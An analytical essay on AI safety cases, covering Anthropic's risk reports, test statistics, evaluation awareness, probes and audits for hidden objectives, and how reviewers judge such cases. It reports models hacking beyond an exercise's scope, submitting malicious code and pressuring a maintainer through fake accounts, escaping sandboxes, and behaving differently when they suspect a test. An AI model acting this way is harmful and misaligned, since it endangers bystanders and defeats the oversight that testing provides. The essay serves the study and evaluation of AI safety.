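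Claude Mythos 5.2's alignment risk was still rated "low" in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that tentatively agrees with the rating, says the model's system card presented the risk as an update to an earlier assessment. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains the argument for the rating in much more detail.

In the February edition, Anthropic worried that a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems might indirectly make a later catastrophe more likely by tampering with those systems or with the organisation's decisions. For example, a model might falsify safety research so that its developer trusted a more dangerous successor. Anthropic prioritised sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, such as from 2% to 3%. Anthropic also included innocent mistakes in important work, which a case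 about dangerous intent would leave out.

A safety case normally covers one system in one setting, whereas Anthropic assesses the risk from all its activities. The August edition of this assessment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. Including Model 2 makes sense because a model that employees use every day could sabotage research even if it is never released.

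The argument has eight main claims about misalignment, which means that a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not want. Misalignment can be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across many situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in some.

| Anthropic's claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Inability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Limited harm |
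| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | No dangerous intent |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Mainly no dangerous intent |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Safeguards |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Safeguards |
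| 7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen | Completeness |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately is low | Limited risk |

The first claim is important because Anthropic can treat a lack of evidence of misalignment as reassuring only if its models would have had trouble hiding misalignment. What the models can't do is therefore still an important part of the argument, but the ability that matters most is now deception.

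The third claim is closest to the top claim in the coding agent's case, and Anthropic supports it with four judgements. It thinks experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current models' alignment each make severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". It thinks experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and the particular training that the current models received each make it "somewhat unlikely". From these four judgements together, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

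Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they do not share a flaw. But both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment. If a series of models had hidden it successfully, both would still look reassuring. In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models might be able to act more covertly, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

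The clearest difference from the coding agent's case is that Anthropic gives its ratings in words. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1%, "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 60%, and every model with severe pervasive misalignment would attempt a catastrophe. The third and sixth claims together would then leave a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, which is 400 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control. If "very unlikely" instead means 1 in 10,000, the chance is four times that limit. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's wording fits either meaning of "very unlikely".

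The change in the risk rating from "very low" to "low" shows that new evidence can affect the conclusion. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it explained that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Yet it continued to release models rated "low," including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, so a "very low" rating was evidently not a condition of release. The ratings alone do not show how much risk would be too much.

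In the February edition, Anthropic justified continuing its work by stating that its development and deployment to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because they kept the company in a position to do other beneficial things. This standard compares costs and benefits, as the formula for the approval threshold does, but Anthropic states no error-cost ratio. It uses phrases such as "somewhat likely" for individual steps. These phrases would be weak support for a release if they described the whole conclusion. The combined result could be much stronger, but readers cannot calculate how strong it is.

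Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint across Anthropic's risk categories. He writes that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", although he thinks most of the decisions are good. In biology, he agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons but wants to know what result would have counted as reaching it. Unless a developer specifies such a result, it can treat each slightly higher score as still too low to matter.

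The February edition also used two measures of risk that can lead to different decisions. The first was how much risk Anthropic's models add to that from other companies' systems. The second was the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A company with equally dangerous rivals might add little risk, but a regulator who approved all of them for that reason would allow a large total risk, so the second measure is the better guide for a rule that applies to the whole industry.

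Writing the argument down lets outsiders examine it even if they cannot repeat the tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report's August edition. Such a review can find gaps between the evidence and the conclusions, but cannot establish whether Anthropic described the evidence correctly.

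### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start the case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. Most AI proposals focus on the decision to deploy a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for example, wrote about a "deployment window" and only noted that developers could adapt their method to decisions about training.

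The York researchers compare this with aerospace. Manufacturers test how engines cope with bird strikes, but they don't call an aircraft safe just because it didn't crash during tests. They also rely on decisions engineers made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Similarly, an AI developer could change a model's training to limit what it learns about weapons. Before building a new type of model, managers could consider whether its reasoning would be harder for people to read.

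Established practice also begins with a risk assessment. Engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate and control each risk, decide how much risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring it. The safety case draws on this work. A company that writes the case without a risk assessment may produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving a decision the company has already made.

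Feakins and colleagues also found that one published AI safety case cited evidence for its claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gave no argument for why that evidence was sufficient. If a model fails 50 hacking tasks, for example, the developer still has to explain why it could not carry out a different attack.

Another disagreement is about when a developer's organisation and training culture matter. Feakins and colleagues read one proposal as implying that these matter only for less capable systems. They suspect the opposite, because people who work with a powerful and poorly understood model have more need of an organisation that notices and reports problems. That seems right for dangerous intent in particular, since employees may see the first signs of it during ordinary work, and the safety case will omit those signs if nobody feels free to report them.

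Their most general argument starts from the reason researchers usually give for using safety cases for AI, which is that they are well established in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries rely on, the industries' experience is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

This is a good objection to relying on the reputation of safety cases, but it does not show that the older methods would work for AI. AI developers know much less than aircraft engineers about what a design change will do, so their records of careful decisions are weaker evidence. These records are still useful because a finished model could behave well to pass a test, but it could not change what its developers decided before it existed.

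The coding agent's case has part of the problem that Feakins and colleagues describe. It uses training records, but the developer searched them for danger only after training the agent. A better case would begin with a list of ways the agent might acquire dangerous intent. The developer would choose rewards that made those less likely, and pause training to investigate if the agent began to deceive its testers. After the sale, the developer would withdraw the case if one of its assumptions failed, such as when a customer found a way to train the agent further.

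Anthropic's reports address some of the criticism. The August edition covers training, ways harm could happen, and a review before employees start using a new model. Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish a new edition every three to six months. But an assessment of models that are already trained can only affect how Anthropic uses them and how it trains later ones.

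## Working out how much the evidence can show

A safety case usually includes tests in which nothing went wrong. How much those tests prove depends on how many there were, how closely they resembled real use, and whether a dangerous model would have failed them.

### Tests that find no failures

Suppose a model has a fixed chance, p, of failing seriously each time someone uses it. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a serious failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no serious failures in those trials, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest value they cannot rule out is about 3/n.

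After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 clean trials, or about 474,000 trials if one of them fails. These figures use the conventional 95% confidence level, which is not based on how harmful it would be to approve an unsafe system or reject a safe one. A regulator who wanted 99.9% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would need about 690,000 clean trials.

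These are rates per trial, but a regulator may set a limit per year. If customers give the model a million jobs a year, and the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of any catastrophe that year, the failure rate per job has to be below 1 in 100 billion. The developer would need 300 billion clean trials to show that.

Engineers of aircraft software met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered requirements as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They showed that if engineers know only that a program has run for a certain time without failing, it has only an even chance of running that long again. To claim a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours after a test of practical length, engineers need very strong reasons to trust the program before the test begins.

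Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would vote on each decision. If the versions failed independently, engineers could measure each version's failure rate and multiply the rates to get a very small number. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that confirming this independence would take at least as much testing as the complete system would need. Experiments had also found that separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

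Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 300,000 trials are manageable for short tasks. Making sure that testers notice every failure is harder. If they catch only half, 300,000 clean trials provide no more evidence than 150,000 would with perfect detection. When UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, a British government research body) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, it treated the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

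The trials also have to represent the situations in which the model will work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, which suggests a very low risk only if the transcripts represent the situations in which the models will work.

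But all four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. In most of the other transcripts, the models probably had no such opportunity. In July 2026, UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. The model took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover different models and somewhat different behaviour. Even so, an average over hundreds of millions of mostly harmless situations would have been a very poor guide to the July exercise.

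### What a pass shows about model M

The 3/n rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model with dangerous intent may not, so a regulator also has to estimate how likely such a model is to pass. The regulator needs that estimate to calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a test result is if the system is safe than if it is dangerous.

Suppose the regulator can approve model M only if the probability of danger is at most 0.1%, because a wrongful release would be 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Suppose also that M has a 5% chance of having dangerous intent before testing, and that a safe model passes the test 99% of the time. Of 10,000 models like M, 500 would be dangerous and 9,500 would be safe, and 9,405 of the safe ones would pass.

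If dangerous models are good at hiding their intent and pass 90% of the time, 450 of them also pass. The probability that M is dangerous, given that it passed, is then 450 out of 9,855, or 4.6%, which is barely lower than before the test. If dangerous models pass only 10% of the time, 50 of them pass, and the probability falls to 50 out of 9,455, or 0.5%. That is about a tenth of what it was before the test, but still five times M's threshold.

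More tests can help. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

odds of danger after a pass = odds of danger before ÷ likelihood ratio.

M starts with odds of 1 to 19 and has to reach 1 to 999, so the combined evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 53. A test that dangerous models pass 90% of the time has a ratio of 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, so M would have to pass 42 such tests, if they were independent. A test that dangerous models pass 10% of the time has a ratio of 9.9, and two passes would be enough.

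Nobody knows the share of frontier models with dangerous intent, so the 5% is open to argument. Disagreement about it matters less when the test is good:

| Probability of danger before testing | Passes needed if dangerous models pass 90% of the time | Passes needed if dangerous models pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 2 |
| 5% (model M) | 42 | 2 |
| 20% | 58 | 3 |

A long series of weak tests also blocks many safe models. If each test wrongly fails 1% of safe models, about a third of them will fail at least one of the 42 tests. The regulator could not ignore such a failure. Dangerous models fail these tests ten times as often as safe ones, so one failure cancels the effect of about 24 passes.

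### Why repeated tests add less than they seem to

The calculation of 42 passes assumes that each test gives a dangerous model a fresh chance of failing. Real tests rarely do, because testers often write the scenarios from the same templates and grade them with the same software, so a model that passes one may pass them all. A model that can recognise when it is being tested may also pass them all.

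Suppose one in five dangerous models recognises every test and always passes, while the others pass each test only 10% of the time. Two passes now leave a 1.1% chance that M is dangerous. Further tests cannot reduce that chance below 1%, because nearly all the dangerous models still passing are the ones that always pass. M could meet its threshold only if fewer than about 2% of dangerous models always passed.

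A regulator cannot learn that percentage by testing M. Researchers would have to build dangerous models on purpose and count how many pass. Even then, a model trained to hide a harmful goal may be easier to catch than one that acquired its goal by accident.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, has become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

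A figure of 96% makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, but it does not suggest that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous, since a safe model could notice the same clues. In the worst case, a dangerous model would behave perfectly whenever it considered that it might be in a test. If it considered this 96% of the time and passed only 10% of the remaining tests, it would pass about 96% of the time overall. M's pass would then lower the probability of danger only from 5% to 4.9%. The real loss of evidence is probably smaller, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

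Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

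The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap, because a test is still sound if a model that suspects it is being tested only mentions this to the user, but the result is useless if the suspicion makes the model abandon a planned theft.

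### The July 2026 incident and its replay

UK AISI's hacking exercise in July shows how much can depend on a test's details. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project. It then created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

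The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode to find out whether this mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's record of its work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator generating the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet.

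When the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, it usually said the attack was harmful and out of scope once they had added about four facts. But it still attacked in every sample, even with sixteen added facts. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a long task, and a test that consists of asking for those answers has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

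Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises, each with a clear target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target. They read the models' reasoning to see why some stopped. The reasons were often mixed, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
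|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same disposition might have gone ahead. Someone who saw only the scores would give both models the same credit.

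The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is also hard to interpret. In just 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be an alignment evaluation, though it identified that purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer models were much more suspicious, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment.

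A different suspicion can have the opposite effect. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. A model that believes no real person is involved may attack more readily than it would in real life, so its 32% attack rate could be too high. Its attacks still broke its instructions. Unless testers know what the model suspected, a regulator can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

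These attacks also do not prove dangerous intent, meaning a lasting disposition to pursue harmful ends. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The errors the researchers classified as clearly invalid always favoured continuing the task. The researchers suspect that the model was biased towards finishing its work, but their evidence about the cause is indirect.

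Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reaches a similar view of the July incident and the earlier break-ins, attributing them to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This offers some reassurance about intent but very little about safety, because an agent that attacks bystanders to finish a task is dangerous whatever its ultimate goals. A safety case that addressed only dangerous intent could therefore be correct about Mythos 5 and still lead to an unsafe release.

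### What the sandbox figures can establish

A sandbox is an environment that isolates a program from other systems. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened one and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. Kovacs (2026) reported the improvement in his headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

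The fall from 39% is large enough to show that Mythos 5.2 behaves very differently from Mythos 5 in this test. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is only two scenarios in a thousand, which could easily be chance. A rate of 3.1% still matters for an agent that works all day, because it would cross the boundary about 31 times in a thousand similar situations.

Anthropic chose the weaknesses to tempt the model, so ordinary work may rarely put a model in such a situation. The figures therefore do not give a failure rate for normal use. They also cannot give a likelihood ratio for intent, because nobody has measured how often a model with dangerous intent would stay inside the sandbox. Such a model might break out less often than a careless one, because an escape that achieved nothing lasting would expose it. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models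 did, so part of the fall may come from better recognition of tests.

The figures are more useful for detecting carelessness about boundaries. A developer could compare versions of a model in the same sandbox to see whether a change in training helped, preferably using scenarios that are equally convincing to every version.

### Behaviour, internal workings and training history

The three kinds of technical evidence in *Affirmative safety* can each fail for a different reason, so together they may provide a higher likelihood ratio than any one of them could alone.

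Behavioural evidence is the easiest to collect in quantity. *Affirmative safety* says it is more convincing when the inputs are numerous, varied and representative, and when some testers actively try to make the model fail. It also describes "sandwiching" experiments, in which a model learns a task from a novice's feedback and an expert then checks the work. If the model has learned to tell the novice what he wants to hear, the training method has failed to prevent deception. These experiments are good evidence about the method but weaker evidence about a capable model that recognises the expert too, for which the likelihood ratio of any behavioural test may be close to 1.1.

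Examining a model's internal workings could do better, because the model may be unable to disguise them. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of a Llama model. When set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. If the same rates applied to dangerous intent, the likelihood ratio would be between about 20 and 99. A pass would then lower M's probability of danger to between 0.27% and 0.05%, a range that includes its threshold.

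The detector's rates probably do not carry over to a model with a hidden goal. The detector identified deceptive responses in situations that the researchers had set up, but such a model may answer thousands of questions honestly before acting on its goal, leaving no deception in those answers to detect.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to the one a regulator faces. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

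This is encouraging evidence for wide access, but one model and four teams are too few to establish a high likelihood ratio. If a dangerous model would go undetected in a quarter of such investigations, the ratio could be at most 4. The experiment also didn't include a safe model for the teams to investigate, so it didn't measure how often they would raise a false alarm.

Internal evidence can also show whether behavioural tests can be trusted. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal representations of being in a test and found that it misbehaved somewhat more often. Repeating this test on every new model would answer part of Cheema's complaint, because a model's behaviour in tests is better evidence if it doesn't get worse when these representations are suppressed. The method works only if researchers have found all the relevant representations.

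Asking for a mathematical guarantee would be more ambitious. Researchers have looked for ways to ensure that a model reports what it believes, but according to *Affirmative safety*, none was known to work for powerful models in 2024. The paper also found few formal guarantees of any safety property for frontier systems.

Training history can show less at present. A reviewer can look for rewards that encouraged cheating, but researchers do not know which kinds of training produce dangerous intent. If half of all dangerous models came from training that looked ordinary, a clean record would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of safety. However, a finished model cannot spoil this evidence by recognising a test. A method of building AI that came with proofs of safety would provide far stronger evidence, but nobody has one that can compete with current methods.

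For M, suppose the behavioural tests have a combined ratio of 1.1 and the training records have a ratio of 2. The examination of M's internal workings then needs a ratio of about 24. If 99% of safe models pass the examination, at most about 4% of dangerous models can pass it for the ratio to be that high. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three kinds of evidence do not share a flaw.

### Testing whether developers understand their models

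Evan Hubinger doubts that testers can reliably catch a capable model in a deception, so in *Towards Understanding-Based Safety Evaluations* (2023) he proposed evaluating how well developers understand their models, in addition to what the models do. A developer would have to explain its model's behavior well enough to rule out the most dangerous kinds of failure. Hubinger wanted developers to be free to choose their methods, including studies of training and tools for examining a finished model.

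This approach is attractive because it addresses why a clean test record can mislead. Two models may give identical answers in every test, one because it is honest and the other because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. More tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart, but an explanation of what produces the answers might. Feynman likewise demanded an explanation of the erosion in the space shuttle's seals.

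Understanding is hard to measure. *Affirmative safety* suggests asking developers to predict how their system will behave in new situations. A correct prediction is impressive if most people would have expected something else. It shows much less if the developer could have guessed the answer from the model's past behaviour or found it by running a copy of the model. Testers would therefore need to choose cases where good and bad explanations lead to different predictions, but dangerous intent may affect behaviour only in situations that nobody can safely create.

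Hubinger acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to run such an evaluation well, but his proposal is still a sensible guide for spending. M's developer would gain more from one examination with a ratio of 24 than from 30 more behavioural tests with a ratio of 1.1 each, even if all 30 were independent.

### Agents that testers may be unable to test safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, argue that behavioural testing cannot show whether some agents are safe. They are concerned with agents trained to plan over long periods to obtain as much reward as possible. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind might get the most reward by taking control of its source and preventing people from interfering.

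To find out whether an agent would do this, testers have to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the agent might take it, and the test itself could cause the disaster. If it is fake, a capable agent might notice and behave well until it has a real one, so good behavior in the test would not show that the agent is safe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

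UK AISI has faced a mild form of this dilemma. It gave its agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and some of them used it against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. These changes make the tests safer, but the tighter internet limits also make them less like the conditions a real attacker would work in. The 100 invented exercises were safer still, but GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the responses it received were fabricated.

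The dilemma does not yet hold in every case. The July exercise was informative and caused no real-world harm, although testers should not count on that again. In the invented exercises, every model except GPT-6 Astra described the internet services it reached as real more often than as simulated. Testers can also offer opportunities with real but small consequences, such as access to a little money or to an easily restored server, but an agent that wanted lasting control might ignore these and wait for something better.

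The argument applies only to behavioural evidence, and it becomes stronger as agents get better at telling real opportunities from fake ones. If an agent could always tell them apart, passing a behavioural test would have a likelihood ratio of about 1. If M were such an agent, its developer would have to get almost all of the ratio of 53 from evidence about M's internal workings and training history.

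## Judging the case

Someone has to read the developer's safety case and decide whether it meets the standard. This reviewer may work for the developer, a regulator or an outside group, but the work is the same, and it goes best in this order:

1. Check the claim and its scope. The reviewer compares the version, uses and period in the claim with what the developer actually plans to release. If they differ, the case goes back.
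2. Look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. "AI is unpredictable" is too general. "The people who checked the code could not have spotted a well-hidden flaw" is a defeater, because the developer can investigate it.
3. Test whether the pieces of evidence share a weakness. For each one, the reviewer asks who produced it, what software graded it and which AI models helped.
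4. Estimate the remaining doubt, including the chance that everyone has missed something.
5. Compare that doubt with the standard, which someone must have fixed before the results came in.
6. Record dissent.

A single dissenting reviewer can change the decision. Suppose the approval threshold is a 1% chance of danger. Four reviewers put the chance at 0.5% and a fifth puts it at 5%. The median is 0.5%, which passes, but the average is 1.4%, which fails. Readers couldn't see this from a report that gave only the majority view. The panel should also choose its method of combining estimates in advance, because otherwise it can pick whichever method gives the answer it wants.

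### A defeater raised and answered

Suppose a developer wants to sell a coding agent to electricity companies, and the approval threshold is a 1% chance that the agent is dangerous. One sub-claim is that the agent does not act as though it had dangerous intent. Part of the evidence is that a check of all the code it wrote in a six-month trial found no planted flaws. The other evidence leaves a 4% chance that the agent is dangerous, so the decision depends on this check.

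A reviewer objects that the checkers might have missed a flaw even if the agent had planted one. The developer responds by having engineers secretly hide 60 flaws in similar code, and the checkers find 57 (95%). If a dangerous agent would have planted one flaw during the trial, the checkers would have had only a 5% chance of missing it. The clean result then has a likelihood ratio of about 20 and lowers the chance of danger from 4% to 0.2%, which seems to answer the objection.

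The reviewer then points out that the engineers' flaws may have been easier to find than the agent's would be. So the developer tells the agent to hide 60 flaws as well as it can, and the checkers find only 24. At that rate, a dangerous agent would escape notice 60% of the time, so the ratio drops to about 1.7 and the chance of danger is 2.4%. The defeater stands, and the case fails unless the developer finds better checkers or other evidence.

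A bad result in this second exercise is more trustworthy than a good one, because an agent can fake a good one. If the checkers had found 57 of the flaws the agent planted, the agent might have hidden them badly on purpose. Both calculations also make the developer's case look stronger than it is, because a patient agent might plant no flaws during a trial.

METR (2026) raised defeaters against a real case, the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* about AI models automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, relying partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but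 it agreed because its own tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field, supported the conclusion.

METR's evidence was useful partly because it did not come from Anthropic's survey and so did not share the survey's faults. But if the developer carries the burden of persuasion, a regulator would have good reason to return a case like this one, because the developer had not shown that its conclusion was right, though it probably was.

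### How safety cases go wrong

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

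Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, and writing the safety case became paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

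Counting the open hazards would have shown that the case was unfinished. A reviewer should also be suspicious of less obvious signs, such as mistakes that all favour the case's conclusion, a good past record used in place of analysis, or the lack of any result that would have changed the authors' minds. Anthropic's reliance on experience with earlier models resembles the argument from thirty years of flying, although Anthropic admits that this experience could be misleading.

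In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away evidence against it. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is *unsafe*. Hazard analysis traditionally does this by starting from a possible accident and searching for ways it could happen.

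One reply is to have the developer write the case for safety and a separate team write the strongest case it can for danger. Haddon-Cave went further and wanted "risk cases" to replace safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and they criticise an influential AI proposal for suggesting that reviewers read one alongside the safety case. They are right that a new label solves little, since it would not have made QinetiQ read the reports. But a team whose job is to find danger has a reason to read them.

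Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby offer another reply in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They keep the safety argument but require whoever writes it to search actively for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and to record each one with its answer. The argument is good enough only when no remaining doubt would change the decision. They also want evidence that distinguishes the claim from its opposite, as a test with a high likelihood ratio does.

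The written record of defeaters is an improvement, because a later reviewer can see which doubts the authors considered and which they never thought of. It does not fully answer Leveson's objection, because engineers who believe their system is safe may think only of defeaters they can answer. Outsiders should therefore do part of the searching, and they need enough time and access to do it properly.

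### Putting a number on the doubt

A numerical threshold is useful only if the reviewer can quantify the remaining doubt. Engineers have proposed several formulas that combine confidence in each piece of a safety case into confidence in the whole. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined these in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They showed that the formulas can give implausible results. They also found little evidence that safety engineers could rely on them, since supporters had mostly offered a single example in which the answer looked sensible.

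A reviewer can still put an upper limit on the chance that some step in an argument fails, even without knowing how the steps are related. Suppose a conclusion follows if ten steps all hold, and the reviewer has a 1% doubt about each. The chance that at least one step fails is then at most 10%, and it could be as low as 1% if the steps would all fail together. A failed step leaves the conclusion without support, but the system may still be safe.

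The result will usually be a range, which is often enough to decide the case. If the reviewer puts the coding agent's chance of being dangerous between 0.3% and 0.8%, the agent passes a 1% threshold because the whole range is below it. If the range is 0.3% to 3%, the developer has not met its burden, because the chance could be above 1%. Publishing the range also lets critics challenge particular numbers, which is the best reason to use numbers even when they are partly guesses.

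Ratings in words, such as Anthropic's "very low", are hard to check against a threshold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "very low" meant the models "do not pose a significant risk", but "significant" is also vague.

American intelligence agencies give such words fixed probability ranges. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and the lowest category, "remote", means 1% to 5%. The scale has no word for a probability low enough to clear the coding agent for release.

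A reviewer who finds a risk described as "very low" in a safety case should ask the developer for a numerical range. If the developer refuses, the reviewer should supply a range, publish it, and use its upper end for the decision, because the developer has the burden of proof and could have been clearer. The reviewer should also ask what rating would stop a release.

People can also agree that a risk is low and disagree about what should follow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which matters if crossing it is supposed to trigger extra precautions.

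### Who judges at present

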